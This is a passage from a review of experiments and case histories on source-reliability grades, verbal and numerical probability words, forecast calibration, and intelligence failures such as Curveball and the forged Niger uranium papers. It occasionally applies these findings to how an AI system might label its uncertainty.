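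The experiment supports half of this proposal, because readers disagreed about what the words meant and a printed 70% removes that disagreement. But none of the captains had to grade a real message, so the study provides no evidence that evaluators could choose good probabilities. Officers who disagreed with their instructors about half of the numbers on a six-level scale might do no better with a hundred levels. Samet expected "formidable problems" with choosing probabilities, wanted evaluators to get regular feedback on how their estimates turned out, and called for trials against the old system before the Army adopted a new one. Phelps and colleagues were more confident, and their 1980 review recommended that the Army start using numerical probabilities. Later reformers have proposed other changes.

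### Discounting a source of known reliability

Even a reader who knows exactly how reliable a source is may use the information badly. *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) tested this by giving problems with a correct answer to 22 enlisted men who had recently trained to interpret aerial and other images for the Army.

Each problem involved two urns. One might contain 90 red balls and 10 blue, and the other 10 red and 90 blue. A coin toss decided which urn to use, somebody drew a ball from it, and an agent reported the colour. The agent told the truth only 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the problem stated the figure. The men had to choose the more likely urn and give the odds in its favour. In most problems the report covered five balls, each returned to the urn before the next draw.

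Nearly everyone chose the right urn. The only exception in the 1,320 five-ball problems came from a man who noted that he thought the agent was lying. But 20 of the 21 men whose answers Johnson analysed said they worked out the odds as though the report were true, then multiplied by the agent's reliability. This method gives the wrong answer because it ignores what follows if the report is false. If an agent falsely reports a red ball, the real ball was blue, which is evidence for the other urn.

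For one ball reported red, with the 90–10 urns, the method compares with the correct odds as follows.

| Agent tells the truth | Correct odds | Odds from multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 4.6 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.8 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 70% | 1.9 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.4 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |

A report from an agent who tells the truth 60% of the time should move a reader from an even chance to 58%, but multiplying gives 84%. If the agent told the truth half the time, the report would provide no evidence, but multiplying would still give odds of 4.5 to 1. The error also grows with how strong the evidence would be if the report were true. With 95–5 urns, the correct odds for a 60% agent rise only from 1.38 to 1.44, while the multiplied odds more than double to 11.4.

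When the agent was perfectly reliable and there were several balls, the men's odds were too low instead. Five red balls from the 90–10 urns favour the red urn by 59,049 to 1, because each ball multiplies the odds by 9. The men said they multiplied 9 by the difference between the number of red and blue balls, which gives only 45 to 1. This caution partly hid their mistake about reliability when agents were fairly reliable, but not at 60% reliability, where their odds were generally too high.

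Johnson also compared their answers with three formulas. The best match multiplied each man's own odds for a perfectly reliable agent by the actual agent's reliability. Its average correlation with each man's answers was 0.80, against 0.31 for Bayes' rule, so the men mostly used the method they had described.

The men in the experiment discounted dramatic and modest claims from a weak source by the same proportion, when they should have discounted the dramatic ones more. This suggests a weakness in any label that shows a source's reliability beside its claim and leaves the reader to combine them. A forum user's claim to have watched the last machines leave the factory, for example, would nearly settle the question if true. A reader who starts from that near-certainty and lowers it only a little because the source is poor will remain much too confident.

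Johnson acknowledged that an urn is very different from an intelligence report. Real sources rarely have a known error rate, and their lies are rarely random. A reader who sees only a D would have to guess the error rate before making the mistake the men made. Johnson suggested three remedies: teaching people how such problems work, making them list what might have happened instead of the reported event, or having a computer do the calculation.

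### When the letter and the number disagree

In 2023 Mandel and colleagues ran two small experiments in which they asked a total of 57 intelligence analysts how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate. Better letters and better numbers both raised the analysts' estimates. Samet's captains had given the number more weight than the letter, but the researchers found no evidence that these analysts did.

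Kelly and colleagues, who include three of the researchers from 2023, then tested 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and later 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades: A1, A5, E1, E5, and either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

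Comparing A5 with E1 shows whether people rely more on the letter or the number when the two conflict. The analysts rated E1 as slightly more accurate, which suggests they relied more on the number. But they rated A3 about as accurate as C1, and C5 about as accurate as E3. The researchers made a dozen such comparisons among the analysts, so one small difference could easily be chance, and the public's accuracy ratings did not differ within any of the pairs.

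The results for trustworthiness were clearer. The analysts rated A5 as more trustworthy than E1, even though the question was about the information and not its source. They also favoured the better source letter in the other two pairs, while the public did so in two of the three. The same analysts leaned towards the source when asked what was "trustworthy" but not when asked what was "accurate". A designer who wants users to think about whether a claim is true should probably avoid labelling it "trustworthy".

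The near-tie on accuracy differs greatly from Samet's results, in which E1 got about 75% and A5 got 38%. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the scenario, since the captains judged a plausible report of an attack, while the later participants saw grades with no report attached. The wording may also have contributed. The captains' 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", which makes a bad first source matter less, while the later study used NATO's newer wording, "completely credible". No experiment in this section tested the effect of this change in wording.

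Leaving out the reports made the comparison cleaner but limits what the study can show. A working analyst knows what a report claims, how it fits with other reports and what would happen if it were wrong, and any of these could outweigh the grade. The experiment measured how much weight people gave each half of the grade, but without reports to check the answers against, it can't show whether that weight was right or whether a grade would have improved their decisions.

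The same limit applies to the finding that accuracy ratings predicted people's willingness to use the information. This held for both groups and all four grades that everyone saw. It suggests that accuracy matters most to users when they have only a grade to go on, but nobody in the study actually used a report.

Analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers. This is weak evidence that ordinary users can read the code about as well as professionals, because only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales, and intelligence work doesn't always involve grading reports every day. Nobody has compared the public with a large group of people who do grade reports every day.

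Kelly and colleagues also re-examined a claim from the 2023 study, in which Mandel and colleagues asked analysts to rate the same grades twice. The analysts' answers changed less when the two halves of a grade agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1. This seemed to show that conflicting grades confuse people.

The measure of change was expected to give lower error scores when answers were close to 0 or 100, as they tend to be for grades whose halves agree. An analyst who rates A1 at 97 can't go more than three points higher the second time, while one who rates A5 at 45 can move much further in either direction. Conflicting grades could therefore look less stable even if analysts found them no harder to read.

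The new study instead used a scoring rule that mildly penalises extreme answers. Under this rule, both the analysts and the public were most consistent on grades whose halves differed moderately, such as A3. The analysts were least consistent on grades whose halves matched. When the researchers applied the new rule to the 2023 data, the earlier pattern disappeared. The average error was 0.20 for moderately different grades, 0.23 for conflicting ones and 0.30 for matching ones.

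This doesn't show that matching grades are harder to read. A rule that penalises extreme answers will tend to count against A1 and E5, just as the old rule tended to favour them. It's fairer to compare grades that all get answers near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, C3, whose halves match, had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, whose halves conflict. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades may be somewhat harder to read consistently, but Kelly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive and recommend a large study that makes this kind of comparison.

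## Experiments on how people read probability words

Sherman Kent and his colleagues approved the phrase "a serious possibility" in an estimate, but his colleagues had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance by it. Kent was most shaken that they had misunderstood one another even after working on the text together. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether its members had really agreed on any of the others.

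That evidence came from a handful of people, who reported afterwards what they had meant by one phrase. Surveys soon added more evidence. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that CIA respondents broadly agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant but disagreed about much else. About two dozen NATO officers read sentences containing such phrases and assigned each a probability, in a test that *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) credits to Kent.

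Later experiments use much the same method with far more people. Each participant reads a sentence containing a probability word, then gives a best guess at the probability the writer meant and the lowest and highest values the writer could have meant. Researchers then check whether the best guess falls inside the official range for that word, or how much the participant's range overlaps with it. For example, the American scale defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%. If a reader takes it to mean 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

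Both scores measure whether the reader understood the writer, not whether the writer's probability was good or whether the reader then made a better decision.

### Printing the range beside the word

Much of this research uses sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel's reports include a key that gives a numerical range for each of its probability words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences adapted from the panel's 2007 report. One group saw only the words, and another could open the key with a click. A third group saw the panel's range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

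| Word | Panel's range | Median best guess, no range in the sentence | Median best guess, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the key helped only slightly, but printing the range in the sentence cut the share of best guesses outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

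People still gave many wrong answers even though the right one was on the screen. Some of the sentences were hard to follow. In one, it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who loses track of a negative will answer at the wrong end of the scale. But confusing sentences can't fully explain the errors, because the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word.

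In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how people read the IPCC's probability words in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports almost 11,000 valid responses in total. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. As before, printing the numerical range beside each word brought readers closer to the official meaning. It also made interpretations more similar across languages.

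In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on the American intelligence scale, whose ranges are less confusing than the panel's because they don't overlap. They assigned 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, to one of four formats. Everyone read the same eight statements from US intelligence reports.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best guesses inside the official range |
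|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Word, with a link to the key | 39% | 64% |
| Word, with the range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Word, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over failed mainly because people didn't use them. Only 47% of the people with a link opened the key, and on average they did so for two statements out of eight. About the same share used the mouse-over, even though the instructions mentioned it. Among people who used these aids, the overlap rose to 44% for the link and 49% for the mouse-over. Those figures probably overstate how much the aids help, since people who bother to open a key are likely to be careful readers anyway.

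The overlap score wrongly penalises a reader whose range is narrower than the official one but entirely inside it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the data without this penalty. Agreement rose in every format, and the advantage of the brackets remained.

An assistant that used a fixed scale and explained it on a help page would be relying on the format that had little effect in this experiment. Putting the definition in brackets next to the word clearly worked better, but the test was easy for that format. Participants had to say what the writer meant by "likely" with the writer's definition in front of them, so the experiment largely measured whether they noticed it.

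### A scale that follows usage

Committees set the official scales, but Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tried to build one from the way people already use the words. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, could substitute for each of eight phrases. The average ratings form a curve for each phrase, and the boundary between two neighbouring phrases is where their curves cross.

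The researchers then tried the new scale on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the values these analysts gave for the phrases fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the scale Britain's Defence Intelligence then used. For most phrases, the British analysts' values were closer to the American scale than to the British one.

Most of the new scale's advantage over the American scale came from the extreme phrases, so the result is less impressive than it looks. When Ho and colleagues dropped "remote chance" and "almost certainly", the American scale did about as well as the new one. The American scale defines "almost certainly" as 95–99%, so if the British analysts also answered in multiples of ten, none of their answers could have fallen in that range.

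A scale based on how people use these words can also lose useful distinctions. The Canadian analysts treated "very likely" and "almost certainly" as practically the same, with best-fitting values that averaged 83% and 84%. A scale that matches this usage gives writers no good way to distinguish a claim that will be wrong one time in six from one that will be wrong one time in a hundred. The climate version of the scale has the same problem, because its "very likely" starts at 75% instead of the panel's 90%. In British and Australian samples, between 40% and 50% of best guesses fell inside the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the panel's, but a wider range will contain more answers whatever its other merits.

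Wintle and colleagues repeated the exercise with 809 members of the public, whose answers fit the American scale better than those of Ho's analysts. There is therefore a stronger case for printing the scale's numbers than for replacing it.

### Differences between readers

Part of the disagreement is that people attach different numbers to the same word. In Wintle's experiment, the standard deviation of the best guesses was 13 percentage points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". People who were better with numbers stayed closer to the official ranges, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

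*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes earlier work suggesting that each person interprets probability words fairly consistently. One reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. A writer who knew the reader could adjust for this difference if it were the only problem.

Many people are inconsistent in how they read probability words. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) asked participants for a best guess of the probability meant by "likely" and "unlikely" and, after some other tasks, for lower and upper bounds. About a quarter of the intelligence analysts and more than half of the other participants gave inconsistent answers, as a best guess outside their own bounds would be. So even a personal dictionary for each user would have limits.

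### Context and base rates

The same reader may also give a word different values in different sentences. In the Illinois experiment, people gave "likely" a higher number when it described rising temperatures on extremely hot and cold days and nights than when it described a four-metre difference in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suggest that vagueness about the event may have affected how people read the probability, because "most extreme", unlike four metres, is open to interpretation. The sentences also differed in other ways, including how serious the events were.

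How common an event seems, its base rate, also affects how people read probability words. A reader might take "likely to close" to mean 85% for a factory whose owner has just gone bankrupt and 60% for a profitable one. But the writer probably considered the bankruptcy when choosing the word, so a reader who reads "likely" as a higher probability because of it counts the same evidence twice.

Training doesn't reliably remove the effect. According to Wintle and colleagues, weather forecasters have learned to pair particular phrases with numbers, but their interpretations vary as much as other people's when the context changes. Readers' own opinions may also matter. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier climate study in which interpretations varied with political affiliation and attitudes to the environment, though the Illinois experiment had found no consistent pattern of this kind. Wintle and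 colleagues found no link between politics and best guesses for intelligence statements, possibly because they asked only where people stood between liberal and conservative, not what they thought about the countries in the reports.

### The direction of a phrase

"There is a small chance the factory has closed" and "the factory is unlikely to have closed" could both describe a 20% probability. The first draws attention to the possibility that the factory has closed, and the second to the possibility that it is still open. A user may phone before driving there after reading the first, but just go after reading the second.

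In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability, so different readings of the probability can't explain the difference.

Kent had noticed this problem when writing. His chart labels a 30% chance "improbable", but he found that calling an important danger improbable sounds much more dismissive than the writer intends. The standard American and British scales have the same limitation, because every American term below the middle of the scale, and nearly every British one, points towards the event not happening.

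In one experiment in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the opposite. Some users may want a recommendation, but an assistant that says "unlikely" may be giving one without having considered how much a mistake would harm the user. Adding "20–45%" after the word doesn't change the recommendation it implies.

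### Whether readers can keep confidence separate

In principle, when analytic confidence drops from high to low, readers should keep roughly the same estimate of the probability but put a wider range around it. "Likely, with low confidence" might mean 70%, with anything from 45% to 90% being reasonable.

Irwin and Mandel ran two experiments, one with 481 participants (41 of them intelligence analysts) and one with 624. Both the analysts and the other participants mixed up probability and confidence, largely treating a statement about the quality of the evidence as a statement about how probable the event was. Words for confidence shifted people's estimates more than they widened the ranges around them.

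This is a serious problem for a label that shows both likelihood and confidence. A user who reads "likely (low confidence)" and lowers the estimate to 55% is discounting the claim a second time for weak evidence, because the assistant already allowed for that evidence when it chose "likely". The American rule of keeping the two statements in separate sentences may not prevent this, because the confusion seems to come from more than sentence structure.

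There is some evidence that people can distinguish between different aspects of confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence*, think "confidence" covers too much and divide it into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much new information could change it. In a survey experiment, each part had a distinct effect on how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. The published version, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, also reports that inexperienced forecasters could consistently tell the three parts apart.

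These results don't necessarily conflict with Irwin and Mandel's. Participants may make the distinction when someone spells out each part, but miss it when they see only "low confidence". In the factory example, "one news report, one unresolved denial, and a company notice would settle it" is harder to mistake for a lower probability than "low confidence" is, although none of these experiments tested that sentence.

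The width of a printed range could also convey some of this information. In the Illinois experiment, readers who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. For "very likely", their median width was 11 percentage points, compared with 23 for readers who saw the panel's full range. Budescu recommends that writers choose the width deliberately. If the standard range for "likely" were 60–85%, an author with good evidence could write "likely (65–75%)".

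Readers would have to know what the range describes. The numbers in "likely (55–80%)" may only define the word, and so be the same for every claim the writer calls likely. A user could easily mistake them for the assistant's uncertainty about this particular factory.

### The dispute over numbers

If readers rely mostly on the printed range, a writer might drop the word. One experiment compared the word alone, the range alone and both together. About 1,200 Canadian and American adults first saw NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. They then read an analyst's judgement about whether half of 1,000 threatened civilians would survive or, in another version, die.

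Among people who saw only the word, the median best guess was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". People who saw the range distinguished the two equally well with or without the word. Part of the difference came from a minority who answered about 50% and gave no range around it. They made up 11% of the word-only group and 0.3% of each of the others, and the researchers suspect that some people can't turn probability words into numbers. The phrase "half of these civilians" may also have contributed by suggesting 50% to people who had seen no other number.

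Adding a probability word to a number may make people read the number less accurately. Knapp and colleagues gave people information about the risks of a cancer treatment. Participants overestimated the risks when they saw only a number, such as "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them by far more when a word such as "common" appeared beside it.

Supporters of numbers also point out that others can check numerical forecasts against outcomes. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen, but "may well" gives no specific rate to check. Ho and colleagues note that some people may avoid numbers partly because using them brings accountability and exposes mistakes. If an assistant used numbers, its developer could check its record in the same way, but would also be more accountable for its mistakes.

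Opponents object that a number looks more exact than the evidence behind it. People do seem to care about this, but they object mainly to the precision. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* reports three experiments on how people express uncertainty. Participants tended to use words for gaps in their own knowledge and numbers for uncertainty about distributions, such as how often something happens across many cases. The difference shrank greatly when the words and numbers were equally precise. Someone who would refuse to say "63%" about a factory may therefore accept "60–80%".

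Budescu and Wallsten proposed the congruence principle, under which an estimate should be as precise as the uncertainty of the outcome allows. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* explains that, under this principle, a forecaster who gives a single figure for something nobody can calculate will lose credibility, while giving a range can preserve it.

The direct evidence on credibility is mixed. Earlier work had suggested that forecasters keep more credibility when they use numbers. Collins and Mandel found the same effect when an event that a forecaster had given a low probability happened. When the event didn't happen, forecasters who had used words kept more credibility, and for high-probability forecasts the format made no difference. Most events that a good forecaster gives a low probability won't happen, so using numbers could reduce the forecaster's credibility somewhat in the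 more common case.

Most of the non-analysts in Irwin and Mandel's experiments preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about evenly divided. Most people in both groups thought the numerical format was more informative. This fits earlier findings that people tend to prefer words when giving a probability and numbers when receiving one. These results don't support the idea that organisations use words because their readers want them.

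Analysts who dislike numbers may also get used to them. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial that Barnes ran in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts added a figure out of ten to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Members of the unit resisted the numbers at first, especially percentages, because they feared readers would assume the figures came from a scientific calculation. Barnes reported that people got used to the numbers and that readers paid more attention to the judgements. This is Barnes's own account of one unit, but unlike the experiments, it covers eight years of real work.

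Another objection is that a number can be clear and still leave the reader unsure what to make of it. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) draws on fuzzy-trace theory, an account of how people remember and use information about risk. The theory emphasises the gist of a message, its bottom line in context. A 30% chance that a shop has closed hardly matters to someone who lives next door, but matters a great deal to someone who has to drive two hours. This is a good reason to add a sentence about what the number means for the user's decision, but not much of a reason to replace "30%" with "unlikely", which gives both people the same bottom line.

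Using numbers doesn't make people better at judging probabilities either. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assessed the judgements of about 2,000 national security officials and found the same biases that are common among the general public, including overconfidence, even though the officials had strong incentives to be accurate. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Researchers could measure the overconfidence and the improvement only because the officials had expressed their uncertainty in a form that could be scored.

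## Accuracy records, intelligence failures and revised grading rules

Analysts in the Canadian unit where Barnes introduced numerical probabilities gave one for most of their forecasts, so researchers could later compare the forecasts with what happened. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) makes this comparison for reports that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011, mainly on the Middle East and Africa. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months.

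### Scored forecasts

The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were plain forecasts. The rest were explanations of past events or predictions that depended on something else happening first. Analysts had given numbers to 1,943 of the forecasts, and two outside experts could clearly determine the outcomes of 1,562 of those. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

About 94% of the Canadian analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score, the usual measure of overall accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The analysts averaged 0.074.

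Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency was 12.7 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes cut it to 4.6 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. They chose this correction using the same forecasts they then tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They also warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasting records.

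Leaving out vague forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When Mandel and Barnes restored the forecasts with unclear outcomes, giving them partial scores, the average score rose to 0.090. When they instead restored the forecasts that had no number because they used words like "could" and "might", counting each as 50%, it rose to 0.097. Both scores are still good. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), started with 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 that could be coded, translating words such as "likely" into numbers. It again found very good calibration, with some underconfidence.

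National security officials did far worse in the surveys behind *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. Some answered in words instead of numbers, which made no meaningful difference.

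The two groups had different tasks. The officials relied on intuition to answer 30 to 40 questions on many subjects. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, discussed their drafts with managers and colleagues, and had to defend the result. The analysts could also choose which forecasts to make, and may have favoured questions they could answer. But easy questions probably don't explain their underconfidence, because it was greater on the harder forecasts.

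*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* summarises smaller American studies with mixed results. In 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates, analysts were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. In 99 forecasts on a range of subjects, they were overconfident in some areas and underconfident in others. A good record in one unit is therefore weak evidence that another unit is accurate. An AI developer would similarly need separate records for, say, answers from memory and answers based on a web search.

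No public record like the Canadian one seems to exist for Admiralty grades. To make one, a service would have to find out what share of its B2 reports were true and compare it with the share for C3 or E5 reports. This is harder than scoring forecasts, because most forecasts eventually prove right or wrong, while a service may never learn whether an informant's report was true. Yet *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes that most intelligence organisations don't track even their forecasts. The good Canadian results support analysts' use of numerical probabilities, but they are not evidence that B2 reports are true more often than C3 reports.

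### What rounding costs

Each standard word for probability covers a range of numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common verbal categories, including those intelligence analysts are currently meant to use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

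If a forecaster is well calibrated, rounding a probability adds the square of the change to the average Brier score. Suppose events given a 22% chance do happen 22% of the time, and an editor replaces the number with "unlikely", which means 20–45% on the American scale. If readers take the midpoint, 32.5%, the score worsens from 0.172 to 0.183, or by about 6%. On a cruder scale where "unlikely" means anything up to a third, taking the midpoint would turn a well-founded forecast of 1% into about 17% and more than triple the score.

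Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision matters most for rare events. Barbara Mellers, another of the researchers, added that coarse categories lose information, particularly from the most accurate forecasters. This counts against Sherman Kent's decision to keep only five levels, since at least some forecasters can make finer distinctions reliably.

The study measured the accuracy of the forecasts, not what readers did with them. It also can't show how precise a writer should be without a record of that writer's accuracy. Most of the numbers from the officials in the surveys were too extreme, which was a much larger problem than rounding. The Canadian analysts did well with just nine possible values between 0 and 10. Still, for an assistant whose probabilities have proved accurate, the study is a reason to print "22%" even alongside the word "unlikely".

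### Curveball

There is no public record of how accurate the grades on individual reports have been, but official inquiries have examined some reports that turned out to be false. The best-known of these reports were about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction before the American-led invasion of 2003.

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trailers and that he had worked on the project. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but wouldn't let American officers question him. The American commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traced his story in its 2005 report.

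Between January 2000 and September 2001 the agency sent out almost a hundred reports based on Curveball's claims. It didn't check whether he was telling the truth, because it saw its role as only passing on another service's material. The one American official who had met him before the war had doubts, partly because Curveball seemed hungover. In autumn 2002 a German officer warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The CIA analysts who relied on him kept defending him because his account was detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already believed about Iraq.

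In October 2002 the US agencies' joint estimate stated flatly that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological agents. The following February, Secretary of State Colin Powell described them to the United Nations Security Council and cited four sources. Curveball was the main one. Another was an Iraqi major. The Defense Intelligence Agency had identified him as a fabricator nine months earlier but had not withdrawn his report.

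After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, before some of the events he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

In Admiralty Code terms, the failure began with the source grade. Curveball had no verified track record, so he should have been graded F (reliability cannot be judged) until somebody established who he was and what he could have seen. Instead, the analysts trusted him because of what he reported. They also had a hundred reports, but all of them came from him, so their number was not evidence that he was honest.

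The major's case was a failure of review, because people kept using his earlier report after the agency had learned that he was unreliable. An assistant could make the same mistake by citing a news story after the publisher had retracted it.

An F on each report might still not have helped readers of the October estimate. The estimate combined material from many sources, so most readers could not see how much of it depended on one man.

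### The Niger uranium claims

Curveball's story rested on one person, while the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger seemed to have support from several governments. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence set out most of the sequence in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence:

1. In October 2001, and again in February and March 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to supply uranium to Iraq. Press reports later identified the service as Italy's. The February report included what it presented as the text of the agreement.
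2. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. Former officials there denied that there had been a sale. One of them, a former prime minister, said a businessman had asked him in 1999 to meet an Iraqi delegation about trade, and that he had taken this to mean uranium.
3. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of papers describing the sale.
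4. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger.
5. In January 2003 President George W. Bush said in the State of the Union address that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.
6. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, announced that the papers were forgeries. One letter, dated 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

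American officials also learned that March that the French assessment had relied on the same papers. The CIA later concluded that the original foreign reports had too. The three reports to the CIA, the papers from Rome and the French statement therefore all came from one source, and the later ones, like copies of a news story, added no evidence that the sale was real.

Wilson's information came from a separate source, but it concerned a meeting in 1999, not a contract. According to the Senate committee, most analysts thought it made the original reports more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their view that a sale was unlikely. A delegation's visit makes an attempt to buy uranium somewhat more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence that Niger had agreed to sell.

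The British claim is harder to classify. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction found that Britain had intelligence from several sources about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, and had not seen the forged papers when it made its assessment. Butler considered it well founded to claim that Iraq had *sought* uranium. So the forgeries explain why the Italian, American and French reports of a deal seemed to agree, but not necessarily everything the British said.

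The check for corroboration failed here. American analysts needed to know what the French statement was based on before treating it as support. Intelligence services often withhold that information from one another to protect their sources, which makes circular reporting difficult to detect. Analysts could also have caught the error by examining the papers themselves. A State Department analyst found them suspicious soon after they arrived, but the CIA didn't look at them closely for months.

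Inquiries examine cases like these because something went badly wrong, and they don't examine a comparable sample of single-source or repeated reports that proved correct. The two cases therefore show how untested sources and shared origins can mislead analysts, but not how often they do. They also can't show whether a better grading scale would have changed the outcome, since the Americans ignored warnings they had. After the war, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service rechecked its main Iraqi sources, and Butler reported that some had held up while others were doubtful. That is closer to an accuracy record, but it covers only a handful of people.

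### Descriptions in place of grades

In 2007 the US Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 206, which sets sourcing rules for finished analysis and was revised in 2015. It requires analysts to cite their sources and describe in words what affects each one's quality, such as the source's access, motive, possible bias or expertise, the age of the information, or signs of deception. The directive also provides for a source summary statement, which explains how strong the evidence is overall and which sources matter most to the conclusion.

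For the trailers, a summary might have read: "This judgement depends mainly on one asylum seeker. We have not questioned him, and no other source with direct access confirms his account." A reader learns much more from this than from a grade of F. The summary also appears in the finished analysis, so people who never see the original reports can read it.

Describing a source in words works only if the writer knows the source's weaknesses and admits them. An analyst who believed Curveball could have described him in good faith as a chemical engineer with detailed first-hand knowledge. Descriptions are also slow to read, and hundreds of them are hard to compare.

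British police went the other way and simplified their codes. Their old form, the 5x5x5, had five levels for the source, five for the information and five for how widely others could share the report. Around 2016 forces began to replace it with the 3x5x2, mainly to make the form simpler. The new levels are:

| Source | Information | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1: reliable | A: known directly to the source | P: permitted |
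| 2: untested | B: known indirectly to the source, but corroborated | C: permitted with conditions |
| 3: not reliable | C: known indirectly to the source | |
| | D: not known | |
| | E: suspected to be false | |

On the old form, officers had to distinguish sources who were "always", "mostly" and "sometimes" reliable. An officer writing up a tip from a member of the public rarely knows enough about that person's record to do this. The new form drops those distinctions, and officers can mark the source as untested. However, "untested" is listed between "reliable" and "not reliable", so a reader could easily take it to mean moderately reliable.

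Most of the information levels now record how the source came to know something, which is usually easier to establish than whether the information is "probably" or "possibly" true. But the officer often has only the source's word for it. Curveball said he had worked on the trailers himself, so an officer who believed this would have graded his report 2A, where A is the best information grade on the form. An assistant would have the same problem if it labelled a web page "first-hand" because its author claimed to have been there.

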